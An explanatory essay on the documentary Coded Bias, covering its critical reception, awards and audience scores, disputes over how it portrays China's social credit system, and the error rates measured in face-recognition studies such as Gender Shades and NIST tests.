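# The reception and criticism of the documentary Coded Bias

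## The film, its reviews, its awards and its audience

*Coded Bias* is a 2020 American documentary, directed by Shalini Kantayya, about computer systems that treat some groups worse than others. Its central figure is Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian-American computer scientist who, as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that face-detection software often failed to detect her face. The film runs about an hour and a half. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020, played online in North America that November, and reached American public television and then Netflix in spring 2021.

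The film is about algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how well or how favourably a computer system treats different groups of people, which can arise without anyone intending it. The Sundance Institute, in *‘Coded Bias’ Exposes the Tech Made without Women and People of Color*, gives the example of a company that trains a hiring program only on the files of men who did well there. The program learns what those files have in common, scores new applicants by how closely they match, and so recommends more men. Kantayya also covers a screening tool Amazon once built that went wrong in roughly this way. MIT News quotes Buolamwini's explanation from the New York Times review, that AI learns from data, and "data is a reflection of our history".

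### What Kantayya filmed

The story starts with Buolamwini building an art project that needed a camera to track her face. The software rarely could, whatever the lighting. Vijaysree Venkatraman recounts in *Coded Bias*, her review for New Scientist, that it easily tracked Buolamwini's light-skinned classmates, and tracked Buolamwini just as easily once she put on a plain white plastic mask.

That was a failure of face detection, the step at which software decides whether an image contains a face. Buolamwini then tested a different kind of program, commercial gender classifiers, which guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. *Gender Shades*, which she published with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in 2018, reported error rates by skin type and sex and showed that they were highest for darker-skinned women.

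Kantayya then travels to London, where she films the campaign group Big Brother Watch handing out leaflets near police cameras that compare passers-by with a stored list of faces (face identification). Two incidents there infuriated a privacy blogger (The New Oil, *Movie Review*, 2021). In the first, a man pulls his shirt up over his face as he nears the cameras, and officers follow him and make him identify himself. Later, three plain-clothes officers stop a black 14-year-old because the system has matched him with somebody else.

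An award-winning teacher in Houston describes how a rating algorithm put his job at risk. The management of a Brooklyn apartment building tries to replace the tenants' keys with face scans. The film also covers everyday state surveillance in the Chinese city of Hangzhou.

Between these scenes, researchers, most of them women, explain what is going on. One is Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* helped interest Kantayya in the subject. Kantayya said in August 2021 that three years earlier she had not known what an algorithm was. O'Neil wants a regulator for algorithms modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that approves medicines.

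Buolamwini testifies at a congressional hearing in Washington and pushes for a federal law on face recognition. Kantayya told TNW (2021), a technology news site, "I didn't know I actually had a film until Joy testified before Congress." Buolamwini also starts the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy and research group that publicises failures of this kind and campaigns for accountability from the companies and agencies responsible. The film therefore explains a technical problem and follows a campaign that was still running when it came out. The Algorithmic Justice League asked supporters to spread the word about the film and host screenings.

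### Release

Sundance selected *Coded Bias* for its US Documentary Competition. Other festivals, including SXSW in Texas, Hot Docs in Toronto and CPH:DOX in Copenhagen, also selected it, according to Sloan Film Summit's *Case Studies* (2022). Then the pandemic closed cinemas. A limited release on 11 November 2020 took $10,236, and a week later the film opened in "virtual cinemas", where people pay an arthouse to watch at home. It aired on American public television on 22 March 2021, in the documentary series *Independent Lens*, and reached Netflix on 5 April.

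Kantayya's team also planned for activists to use the film. Firelight Media, an organisation that supports documentary makers, published the team's account of its "impact campaign", in which staff contacted groups already working on algorithmic justice, asked how the film could help them, and put together a free toolkit.

### What critics wrote

In a favourable review, Nick Allen admitted that a documentary about data and algorithms might sound dry, but praised Kantayya's pacing, her many concrete cases and the way she filmed activists at work instead of looking back on events. The film left him alarmed but hopeful. John Fink, also favourable, wrote in The Film Stage that the material could have turned academic in other hands, and gave Buolamwini's personality part of the credit for avoiding this. Venkatraman thought the choice of experts, most of them women of colour, was fitting.

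In The New York Times, Devika Girish admired how Kantayya moves between practical and political complaints. In Girish's reading of the film, faulty software is a problem, but flawless software would still endanger people's liberties. David Rooney of The Hollywood Reporter found the case against big data persuasive and called the film a "chilling plunge into Orwellian reality". Rooney's comments are taken from the *Coded Bias* website, which is publicity and prints only praise. By the time of the Netflix release, Vice's *‘Coded Bias’ Is the Most Important Film About AI You Can Watch* was recommending the film for high school classrooms as a digestible introduction.

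Brian Tallerico saw *Coded Bias* at Sundance along with two other films from the same competition, and reported that all three had disappointed him to some degree, *Coded Bias* the least. He found the subject fascinating, and his one real objection was to the film's length. He thought an episode of *Frontline* or a segment of *60 Minutes*, two American current affairs programmes, could have covered the subject just as well and perhaps with more urgency.

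The New Oil's blogger recommended the film wholeheartedly but disagreed with Allen about the pacing. The blogger found the first 15 minutes "painfully slow", wanted more of the London scenes, and was distracted by the restless camera angles in the interviews.

### What the 100% means

*Coded Bias* had a Tomatometer score of 100% from 49 reviews on its Rotten Tomatoes page in November 2026. Another tally gives the same score from 52 reviews. The Tomatometer is the percentage of critics whose reviews the site classes as positive, so an enthusiastic review and a mildly favorable one count the same. If all 49 critics had given the film six out of ten, and the site had classed each of those reviews as positive, the score would still be 100%.

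Annlee Ellingson's review for CineWomen, from August 2022, shows how this works in practice. Ellingson wrote that the topic was "far too big" for one film and that *Coded Bias* "struggles to connect the dots" between its issues, then allowed that it does prove its central point about biased technology. The site files this among the reviews behind a perfect score. (It is also close to the reverse of Tallerico's complaint. He thought there was too little here for a feature.)

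Average scores are more informative than the share of positive reviews, and they suggest that critics generally thought the film was good. Apple TV's listing for *Coded Bias* gives the critics' mean rating as 7.9 out of 10, alongside 49 positive reviews out of 49. Metacritic, which uses a weighted average, gives the film 73 out of 100, though from only seven reviews.

Not every reviewer approved of the film. The World Socialist Web Site (2021) published a critical review in May 2021. Ashley Sosa gave the film two and a half stars out of five in Video Librarian that October, but called its presentation engaging.

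### Awards and nominations

Publicity for documentaries tends to run prizes and nominations together. *Coded Bias* won prizes at four events whose organisers have published the results themselves.

In September 2020, the Calgary International Film Festival jury named *Coded Bias* Best International Documentary Feature, a prize worth 1,000 Canadian dollars. In its statement, printed in full in *CIFF* (2020), the jury praised the film's artful examination of what technology does to marginalised communities and thanked it for "sounding the alarm at a crucial moment in history". The festival's *CODED BIAS* page confirms the prize and also lists an audience award. That award belongs to Generation Next, the festival's programme for high school students, so it represents a narrower audience than its name suggests. The programme drew more than 3,200 students in its first two years, according to the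 festival's *Announcing #GenerationNext & #ChipInForKids* (2020).

At the Hamptons festival in New York State, Kantayya won the New York Women in Film & Television Award for Excellence in Documentary Filmmaking, which was new in 2020 and came with $1,000. HamptonsFilm, which runs the festival, says the award honours an outstanding female filmmaker with artistic vision and dedication to her craft. The festival's prize for best documentary went to *Collective*, a Romanian film.

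In March 2021, the Geneva festival on human rights gave *Coded Bias* a prize in its reportage competition. The World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT) sponsors the prize, worth 5,000 Swiss francs. According to Cineuropa's *El FIFDH anuncia los ganadores de su 19a edición* (2021), the jury said the film "powerfully depicts the threats that artificial intelligence poses to our liberties", and named racist and sexist biases among them. OMCT's *Annual report 2021* adds that the jury also chose the film because it shows that determined action can make the future better than the present, which Allen had also liked about it.

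The Social Impact Media Awards (SIMA) gave *Coded Bias* three prizes in 2021: Best Director, Best Sound Design and a jury prize for "Transparency". Best Documentary went to *Welcome to Chechnya*. There were 40 finalists from 20 countries, according to Cinema Without Borders (2021). SIMA's *2021 WINNERS* (2021) lists the film's prizes with a synopsis but no jury statement, so one can only guess at the jury's reasons.

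The juries that explained their decisions talked mostly about the film's subject and its timing. Only Calgary's jury praised the film-making, calling the film "artfully and thoughtfully crafted". Two of the four events exist to promote human rights or social change, so it is not very surprising that a film about civil rights and a campaign did well there. Calgary's award is better evidence of broad appeal, since Calgary is a general festival and gave the film its top prize for an international documentary.

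The nominations are more prestigious but are weaker evidence of acclaim. PBS's *Coded Bias* page lists the film as a nominee for the Sundance Grand Jury Prize, but Sundance has no separate shortlist for that prize, so every film in the competition counts as a nominee. The jury chose *Boys State*, about Texan teenagers who build a mock government. *Coded Bias* does not appear in Sundance Institute's *2020 SUNDANCE FILM FESTIVAL AWARDS ANNOUNCED* (2020). The special award for social impact, which might have suited it, went to a film about lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union.

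The film was later nominated for four awards but won none of them. The International Documentary Association's *Shalini Kantayya, Director/Producer* page mentions a Critics' Choice nomination for best science documentary and a Cinema Eye Honor nomination for animation. ITVS, which co-presented the television broadcast, records an NAACP Image Award nomination in its *Coded Bias* entry and also lists a 2022 News and Documentary Emmy nomination for outstanding science and technology documentary.

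### Viewers

Rotten Tomatoes users seem to have liked the film much less than critics did. The site's Popcornmeter, the share of users who rate a film positively, was 60% in November 2026. This gap does not necessarily mean that reviewers approved of the film's politics and the public did not.

The audience score cannot support so strong a conclusion. Rotten Tomatoes gives the sample only as "50+", so the score may rest on as few as fifty people. Suppose there were exactly fifty, thirty of them favourable. If they were a random sample of viewers, the true share could lie between about 46% and 74%. That range is still well short of 100%, so chance alone would not explain the gap between the score and 100%. But the raters were people who felt strongly enough to rate a documentary online, and with so few of them a small group can change the result considerably. Without a dozen of the hostile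 ratings, the same thirty favourable ones would make 79%.

The film's 60% user score on Rotten Tomatoes looks low for a documentary of this kind. The site shows four other documentaries next to it that also have 100% from critics, and the three with user scores have 85%, 90% and 96%. The site doesn't show why about twenty users rated the film unfavourably. The six user comments on its main page are all favourable, including one from a user who gave it 8 out of 10 but wondered whether there was enough material for a feature.

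The number of viewers is even harder to establish. The box office takings, earned during a lockdown, equal perhaps a thousand tickets at ordinary prices. PBS gives the broadcast date on its page for the film but no audience figure. The New Oil's blogger remembered seeing the film high in Netflix's American top ten ("I think #4?").

The daily charts do not support this, at least for the first week. Netflix titles usually entered the list the day after release. The comedy *Thunder Force*, for example, came out on 9 April and was first in the 10 April chart at The Numbers, a site that archives film industry data. The equivalent day for *Coded Bias* was 6 April, but it is not among the ten titles in The Numbers' *Netflix Top 10 in the United States for April 6, 2021* (2021), or in the charts for the next five days. The action film *Sniper: Ghost Shooter* was tenth on 11 April. The blogger can't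 have been looking at a films-only ranking on those days either, because each of the six charts includes at least five other films. The post may date from later in the month, or the blogger may have misremembered (the question mark is the blogger's own).

Netflix is so large that the film could still have had a large audience without reaching the top ten, and the American charts don't show how popular it was in other countries. Better data began too late to cover the film's arrival on Netflix. The country-by-country rankings in *Netflix Top 10 Country Search*, from What's on Netflix, begin in July 2021, three months after the film arrived, and Netflix's *What We Watched* reports, which count hours viewed, started later. None of these sources would capture group viewing, and the film has had a good deal of it. The University of Oxford's *Coded Bias World Tour* page describes a series of screenings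 in different countries, each followed by a discussion for technologists, policymakers, teachers and local people.

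## How the film compares China with Western democracies

Kantayya set only one short sequence of *Coded Bias* in mainland China, but much of the film's political argument depends on it. Critics have objected that the sequence caricatures China, is too brief, gets facts wrong, and is hard to reconcile with the film's call for regulation. A couple of these objections are in tension with each other.

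### The Hangzhou scene

In the film, a young woman with a skateboard pays for things in Hangzhou by scanning her face. TNW mentions groceries, and David Rooney's *'Coded Bias' Review* in The Hollywood Reporter mentions a soda from a vending machine. She also praises the social credit system, a set of Chinese government schemes that record and publicise breaches of law and contract. People abroad often describe it as one score for each citizen. To her, face recognition and social credit belong together "because your face represents the state of your credit". In her view, she can use a score to decide at once whether to trust somebody, without spending time getting to know them.

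Kantayya told Luke Parker, in *I Have Never Seen Power Like This Before*, that the skater's opinions surprised her when the translation came in. Kantayya kept the scene partly because the skater looks "kind of counterculture, like a lot of us".

Two Americans comment on the scene. Before it, a speaker tells viewers that what Chinese citizens say about the Communist Party affects their own social credit scores and those of their friends and family. The speaker calls this "algorithmic obedience training", a phrase Kantayya credits to Cathy O'Neil. After the scene, the futurist Amy Webb addresses Americans who are glad they don't live in China. She argues that algorithms score them too, and says the key difference is that "China's transparent about it". According to Webb, these scores affect what Americans pay for toilet paper, which mortgages they see and whether a database marks them as likely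 criminals.

In the broadcast transcript, Kantayya places the China segment right after Buolamwini's point that a system able to classify her perfectly would only make surveillance easier. The film then returns straight to a democracy, where London police who are scanning faces in the street stop the 14-year-old boy.

### Three approaches to data

In an interview with Stanford HAI (2020), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Kantayya described the film as a comparison of three national approaches. In China the government has unfettered access to data. Britain and the rest of Europe have the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law that treats control over one's data as a human right, though she thought it needed enforcement. The United States, which she called the "wild, wild west", is home to the big technology companies and has no meaningful rules for them.

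This ranking puts Europe at the top and doesn't fit very well with Webb's line. If Chinese officials can see everything and American companies merely lack rules, the two countries differ in more than openness. Kantayya seems to want to show China both as a different kind of regime and as a mirror for Western democracies. In Mjølkeråen's *HotDocs Interview* (2020), she compared the Hangzhou scene to an episode of *Black Mirror*, the television series about technological dystopias, and said it was "showing us where we are all going".

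Kantayya made a better argument than Webb's one-liner when she told the British magazine Huck that democracies are "picking up the tools of authoritarian states", often with no democratic rules in place. The two ideas can be reconciled on this view, because democracies and authoritarian states use the same tools under different systems of government, and how much that difference matters depends on the law.

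Europe's place at the top of the ranking is open to question. Silkie Carlo, who directs Big Brother Watch, says in the film that the London police had no legal basis for their face scanning, even though Britain had GDPR. Kantayya said in both the Huck and TNW interviews that she could at least film the scanning in London. American police use face recognition too, she said, but no law there would have made the process visible to her. She is crediting Britain with the same visibility that Webb finds in China.

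### China as a foil

In *How Artificial Intelligence Becomes Racist*, a short and otherwise favourable review for the arts site Hyperallergic, Dan Schindel (2020) was disappointed that Kantayya falls back on "orientalist tropes" when she presents China as a grim future that America might share. Such tropes are stock images of Asian societies as alien or threatening, which define the West by contrast.

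Schindel makes this point in one sentence and leaves much of the argument unstated. Most Western viewers already fear Chinese surveillance, so they recoil when Kantayya shows them a skater who welcomes it. The film uses its only scene in mainland China to warn about the West. Viewers learn what America might become, but nothing about how people in China argue over surveillance or whether the skater's opinion is common. The experts who explain the system to them are American.

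Other lines in the film support this reading. Carlo calls London's cameras "China-style surveillance". Someone at the same protest objects that England isn't a communist state. At the congressional hearing, a member describes China as the dystopian path that American society does not have to take.

But Buolamwini answers that member by changing the subject to Facebook. She says the company has 2.6 billion users and has filed a patent for identifying shoppers by their faces and giving each face a trustworthiness score. Kantayya also includes protesters in Hong Kong, who dazzle police cameras with laser pointers and spray-paint the lenses outside a Chinese government office. They take some personal risk to fight surveillance, so they don't fit the stereotype of passive subjects.

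Harry Solomons makes the fullest defence of the comparison, in Loud and Clear Reviews' *Coded Bias Film Review*. He grants that privacy activists in Europe and North America use social credit as a bogeyman to describe the worst possible outcome. He thinks Kantayya deliberately uses this fear to ask harder questions about the trust Western audiences place in their own companies, while still condemning China's breaches of privacy, which he calls a "remarkably difficult balancing act". He argues that China is at least open about the data it collects and the reasons for its decisions, and asks why it should scare people more than the unknowable power of Silicon Valley.

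Several others read the film the same way. A critic for the Indian news site The Wire noted the criticism of China's social credit score, then pointed readers to the 117 million Americans whose faces are in police databases. Rooney thought the American version was arguably more insidious because it works by stealth. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the comparison before the film came out, arguing in *Replacing Judgment with Algorithms* (2016) that China's plans had a lot in common with the systems that already score everyone every day.

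Solomons is right that Kantayya doesn't use China to flatter the West, which is usually the worst part of an orientalist contrast. But his defence doesn't address the other part of the complaint. Kantayya's argument that Silicon Valley is as frightening as China depends on China being frightening, and for that she relies on what viewers already believe. In *China's social credit score*, Vincent Brussee criticises a general habit of treating China as an abstract "negative opposite" of "us" rather than a real place with real people. He wasn't writing about *Coded Bias*, but his description fits the commentary around the Hangzhou scene fairly well.

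### How much time China gets

Adrienne Massanari, in *Algorithms Aren’t the Real Problem; Culture is*, a piece for the documentary site Docalogue, has nearly the opposite complaint. She thinks the film puts scholars and activists from the Global North at its centre and hardly explores what these technologies mean for the Global South. The look at social credit is her "notable exception", and she finds it too brief. (She has other criticisms, about history and economics, which concern the film's depth.)

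She is mostly right on the facts. The campaigns Kantayya follows are in the United States and Britain. Gaurav Pai, writing alongside Massanari, cites the film's visit to South Africa as a sign of its global reach, but the visit amounts to a conversation about how identity papers once controlled people's movements.

The film lacks a Chinese lawyer, a journalist who covers the system, or somebody on a government blacklist, any of whom could have corrected the script. If Kantayya had only added more of the same material, such as a longer scene of people paying with their faces with the same commentary, she would have strengthened Schindel's complaint.

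### What the social credit system is

The objection that the film is factually wrong is the most damaging and the easiest to check. Kantayya repeated the claim about friends' scores to Parker and Stanford HAI, and Rooney, reviewing the film, treated points for party loyalty as established fact.

China has no national score of this kind. In *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, an article republished by the Washington think tank Brookings, Jamie Horsley describes a patchwork of government databases whose main purpose is to make people and firms obey the law, honour contracts and comply with court judgments. Agencies share records of violations and put serious offenders on public blacklists, and other agencies then restrict what those offenders can do. An adult who has never run a business, borrowed money, broken the law or defaulted on a judgment is unlikely to be in the database.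 Horsley wrote the article in late 2018, more than a year before the Sundance premiere, so the correction was available while Kantayya was still filming.

Brussee, an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute on China, reached similar conclusions from the records of cities meant to showcase the system, including Hangzhou. In *China's social credit system is actually quite boring*, he reports that these cities mainly target companies, and that about 75% of the people and firms on blacklists nationally are there because they ignored a court order. The technology is unimpressive, with some departments in the city of Hefei uploading no more than a hundred pieces of data a week. In *China's digital paradox*, he describes the system as fragmented and run almost entirely by humans, without AI.

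One source of the score is private business. Sesame Credit, run by an affiliate of the Hangzhou company Alibaba, gave customers a score that earned them rewards and easier credit. WIRED UK's *The complicated truth about China's social credit system* (2022) notes that people often confuse the official system with corporate scores that take in shopping habits and friendships. This confusion could explain the film's claim about friends. The skater may also have had a commercial score in mind, though that is a guess.

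The other source is a group of local experiments, which give O'Neil's description some basis. Brussee records that the city of Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and commenting online. In Rongcheng, volunteers watched their neighbours, who could lose points for quarrelling or leaving snow on the porch. Many such schemes never got going, or drew criticism in China's official media. In 2019 the central government declared that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and reward-only in 2021.

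The claim about families also has some basis. Horsley mentions a student who lost a university place because his father had not repaid a bank loan. However, this was a mistake in applying a blacklist and did not involve a score passing from father to son.

The film therefore took the worst features of a few local pilots, probably mixed in some features of a private loyalty scheme, and presented the result as national policy. Its description has also become less accurate over time, because later policy has moved further towards rating companies. In March 2025, China's State Council announced a guideline with 23 measures, meant to build a unified national market. The guideline extends social credit to "all types of entities", but Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) reports that the new rules still contain no universal score for individuals and concentrate on business. The penalties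 are commercial too. Giulia Interesse writes in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that firms the authorities class as seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings.

A plan that the State Council's general office released on 29 March 2026 goes further in this direction. Its title, which Larry Backer (2026) translates as *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, limits it to enterprises. According to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026), the plan includes unified evaluation rules and standard channels for publishing the results, partly so that small firms can borrow more easily. When Brussee wrote, companies in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, could already look up an overall credit score. Alibaba had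 the highest possible score during a government crackdown on technology companies.

### Whether China is "transparent"

These findings also weaken Webb's line, which Schindel and Solomons both rely on, though they are on opposite sides. Schindel thinks the line makes the film's use of China inexcusable, and Solomons bases his best question on it.

The Chinese government can't be transparent about a citizen score if there isn't one, but the system that does exist is open in some ways. The government publishes the rules, and the blacklists are public because shaming people is part of the punishment. But Horsley found that the standards for listing people are not always clear, and that officials don't always notify people or let them contest the decision. When one man's credit card application was refused, he learned that nobody had told his bank he was off the blacklist. In the film, O'Neil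 makes much the same complaint about American algorithms, saying that people suffer harm without an explanation or an appeal.

Political control is even more secretive. Brussee argues that Beijing has little need for a score covering a mostly well-behaved population when it already has "covert tools" for suppressing dissidents. The state mostly leaves the surveillance and repression of dissidents and minorities to programmes other than social credit, Brussee writes. Local officials do sometimes use social credit for political ends. One city blacklisted a person for online comments about a Covid outbreak, and a county in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who protested against Mandarin-language teaching.

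Those programmes are well documented. Brussee names the Golden Shield and Sharp Eyes, the second of which aims at full video coverage of key public spaces in Chinese cities. In Xinjiang, Wall Street Journal reporters found a surveillance state they considered deeply dystopian. They later wrote a book about it, which includes chapters on Hangzhou. In The China Project's *The age of state surveillance*, they call what they saw in Xinjiang the "stick" and a safer, more convenient life the "carrot". They add that the Chinese state uses a lot of American technology for this surveillance.

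Kantayya filmed the rewards of China's social credit system, but nobody in *Coded Bias* mentions Xinjiang. This omission seems a worse failing than the film's mistaken account of the social credit score. By including Xinjiang, she could have shown a real case of the danger she was warning about and a direct link to American companies. *Social Credit in China* (2021), which New York University's human rights centre (CHRGJ) published about two weeks after the film reached Netflix, makes the general point that false accounts of social credit distract people from its real dangers.

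The American half of Webb's comparison holds up better. Asia Society's *Exploring AI Issues Across the United States and China* recounts that a government audit in 2016 revealed that the FBI ran a searchable database of nearly 30 million photographs. An FBI unit had also been using driving licence photographs from at least 16 states since 2011. Three years after the audit, House Oversight Democrats reported that the FBI had still not adequately addressed five of the auditors' recommendations. This was secrecy, but a public auditor exposed it, and Congress then questioned the FBI about it in an open hearing. Webb's line does not account for that difference, which matters because the film's own climax is a congressional hearing.

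### Asking the state for rules

Michael McCaffrey raises a different problem in *Coded Bias: Documentary Review and Commentary* (2021). He finds the film "at cross-purposes with itself", because Kantayya condemns what the Chinese and British governments do with technology and then celebrates activists who want the American government to assert itself more. A version of the review first appeared at RT, a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in making Western critics of surveillance look confused. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't answer the argument. (McCaffrey's main complaint, about the film's attention to race and gender, is a separate matter.)

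State surveillance and laws that limit surveillance are different things, even though the same legislature may be responsible for both. Buolamwini was asking Congress to limit face recognition. The House Oversight Committee's memo for the hearing (2019) put government use of the technology on the agenda along with commercial use. Quartz reported that the committee's chairman, Elijah Cummings, told the hearing that people needed more protection for their rights to free speech, privacy and equal treatment, all of which are constitutional limits on government. According to the Daily Herald, Cummings saw the open question as whether to impose a moratorium or an outright ban. The bans in San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland, which Kantayya reports near the end of the film, stopped city governments from using face recognition. Carlo argues for such limits early in the film, saying that trusting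 the present government is not enough and that people need "robust structures".

McCaffrey's point is stronger against O'Neil's proposal for a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which would give the state new powers, though over companies and their products. A government can regulate companies strictly and still watch its citizens. China does both, and Brussee considered its draft rules on recommendation algorithms in many ways an example for the European Union. A law that restrained Facebook but exempted the FBI would not address McCaffrey's worry, nor would a law that the FBI could ignore as it had ignored its auditors.

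## Breadth, technical depth and what viewers learn

Some reviewers of *Coded Bias* think Kantayya crowds in too many loosely connected stories, and others think she explains too little about how the systems work. Fewer stories and more explanation might have satisfied both groups, but the film would have lost the range that many of her admirers liked.

### Too many stories

Annlee Ellingson, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, thought such a "succinct" film was especially unsuited to such a big topic. Harry Solomons of Loud and Clear Reviews found the film occasionally "bloated by its broadness". He suspected that Kantayya wanted to expose as many injustices as she could rather than examine a few closely. He excused this whenever she turned from advocates to victims, especially Daniel Santos, the Houston teacher.

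The blogger Terence Eden rated the film "Excellent" in *Movie Review: Coded Bias*, but thought the subject could easily have filled a series. The social credit material felt to him like part of another documentary. A reviewer for the Iowa magazine Little Village wrote that Kantayya sometimes conflates flaws in data-driven methods with the political motives of a surveillance state, and that coded bias "is not the same as just straight spying on you".

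Santos's story, the one that moved Solomons most, is more about due process than bias. According to the film's *Educational Discussion Guide* (2020), he and other Houston teachers won a settlement from their school district in 2017. Nobody could understand how the algorithm had reached its scores or mount a proper appeal, so the teachers didn't need to show that it treated one group of them worse than another.

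Like the others, though, it involves an organisation using a system on people who can't inspect it. Cathy O'Neil makes this connection when she says her biggest worry is power, and who owns the code. Ellingson's complaint that the film "struggles to connect the dots" is therefore a bit harsh, but the title and publicity do suggest a narrower theme than the one the stories share. A reviewer for the site Toisto agreed with Ellingson about the size of the topic but thought Kantayya kept her focus throughout.

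### How much the film explains

Complaints about depth are often mild. Ashley Sosa noted in Video Librarian that Kantayya keeps technical details to a minimum, and thought viewers might like or dislike this depending on what they already knew. The Spool's reviewer liked the everyday language because lay viewers could follow it. Eden found some arguments simplified for a Netflix audience, which he thought understandable in a film with 90 minutes to change people's minds. He thought readers of recent books such as *Algorithms of Oppression* probably wouldn't find anything new, and suggested everyone else treat the film as a "teaser trailer" for the books.

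In PBS's *Filmmaker Q&A*, Kantayya said that translating "the unseen hand of algorithms" into pictures was challenging, and that she used personal stories and graphics to do it.

Massanari makes a more serious objection, that the simplification can mislead. She sees an algorithm as one part of a larger arrangement that includes business goals, company policies and the people involved. When reporters write about "algorithmic" bias and leave out the rest, a company can blame the algorithm and avoid answering for its own decisions.

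This objection applies to one of Kantayya's devices, an animated voice for artificial intelligence drawn from the tweets of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse within hours of its launch. Gaurav Pai, writing alongside Massanari, quotes the voice introducing itself as "an invisible gatekeeper" that decides who gets hired and fired. But an employer buys the program and chooses to act on its scores. The interviews partly correct this impression. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist, tells viewers that the AI we actually have is "just math", and O'Neil talks about the people who deploy it.

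Massanari also wanted the film to place Buolamwini's work in the much longer history of racial bias in photography and film, so that viewers didn't take the problem for a new one. Kantayya does include some history, but Pai's examples of it are the founders of AI research at Dartmouth College and the chess computer Deep Blue. The history of photography has a direct technical bearing on the film's subject. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades* that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. A badly exposed photograph contains less information for any program to use, so some of the problem can start before an algorithm runs.

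### Detection, classification and identification

A fuller account would also have separated three tasks that people tend to call "facial recognition". The mask scene is about detection (finding a face), *Gender Shades* is about classification (guessing a person's sex), and the London scenes are about identification (matching a face to a list). A program can be good at one task and bad at another, and the mistakes have different consequences. When detection failed, Buolamwini's art project didn't respond to her, but a mistaken identification can get somebody arrested.

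For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries that gave them a wide range of skin colours and plenty of women. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products misclassified these shares of each group:

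| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's product classified 87.9% of all the portraits correctly, which hides how badly it did on darker-skinned women. It got about 94 of roughly 270 wrong. (The film's discussion guide puts the highest error rate at 37%, which is slightly too high.)

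Portraits from the African parliaments varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and the members had many different skin types. Microsoft's product made mistakes there only on darker-skinned women. Image quality therefore couldn't fully explain the gap, and skin colour may not either. The researchers suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, and Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men.

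These results describe three products as they were in 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru left detection and identification to future research, so the 34.7% figure does not measure how often police software identifies the wrong person.

Better evidence on matching faces comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency that tests the software. Its 2019 study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Its continuing tests, described in *FRTE Demographics*, separate two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and poor photography, such as underexposing dark skin, is a common cause. A false positive is a match between two different people. It can happen even with excellent photographs, for instance if the developers trained the software on too few faces from some group.

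In June 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother presented newer results on how often one program wrongly matched two different men aged 20 to 35 (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). The program gave each pair a similarity score and declared a match above a threshold that was the same for everyone. It wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, roughly 15 times as often. But the rate for men born in Vietnam was about 1 in 1,600, almost as high as Ghana's, so "software fails on dark skin" is a poor summary of the results.

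Grother's figures can't show how much skin tone matters, because NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, it is still unclear which aspects of appearance cause the differences. The same report describes large improvements in accuracy that have not removed the gaps between groups.

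Comparing a face with a whole list multiplies the risk of a false match. If police compared a passer-by with 100 men of his own age group and country of birth, using Grother's threshold, a Polish man would have about a 0.4% chance of a false match and a Ghanaian man about 6%. Some programs search lists in a different way, so NIST also tests searches directly. In Grother's examples from those tests, the false alarm rate ranges from about 1 in 1,300 searches for men born in eastern Europe to 1 in 16 for women born in East Asia.

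The film's publicity has become more careful in describing what Buolamwini discovers. In the Sundance synopsis, reprinted in What Not to Doc's *2020 Sundance Docs in Focus*, she discovers that "most" face-recognition programs fail to "identify" women and people with darker skin accurately. On the *Coded Bias* website, she now discovers that "many" technologies do not accurately "detect" darker-skinned faces or "classify" women's faces.

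The new verbs fit what Buolamwini did. "Many" is safer than "most", since tests of three products can't establish much about most software. But *Gender Shades* is not evidence that many programs fail to detect faces. The discussion guide's own synopsis is better than either version because it compares groups, saying that many of these technologies fail more often on darker-skinned faces or the faces of women than on others.

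### The London figure

In his review for The Film Stage, John Fink mentions "a 90% false-positive rate in facial recognition" without explaining what it is 90% of. A reader could easily conclude that the cameras wrongly flag nine out of ten people. That can't be right, because the London police would then have been stopping almost everyone on the street.

The figure makes much more sense as a share of alerts. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are on the police list. If the software flags all five, along with 45 people who are not on the list, police receive 50 alerts, of which 45, or 90%, are wrong. But the false-positive rate, which is the share of people not on the list who are flagged, is 45 out of 9,995, or less than half of one per cent.

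Most of the alerts are wrong because wanted people are rare. If 500 of the 10,000 people were on the list, the same software would flag those 500 and about 43 others, so only 8% of its alerts would be wrong.

Both figures are valid. Someone deciding whether to walk down the street might care about the small one, but the 90% matters to an officer deciding whether to stop a 14-year-old, because an alert that is usually wrong is weak grounds for stopping anybody. The mistakes may also be unevenly distributed between groups. If half the crowd belonged to a group with ten times the false-match rate of the other half, about 41 of the 45 people wrongly flagged would come from that group. Kantayya could have used this calculation to tie the London scenes much more closely to Buolamwini's research.

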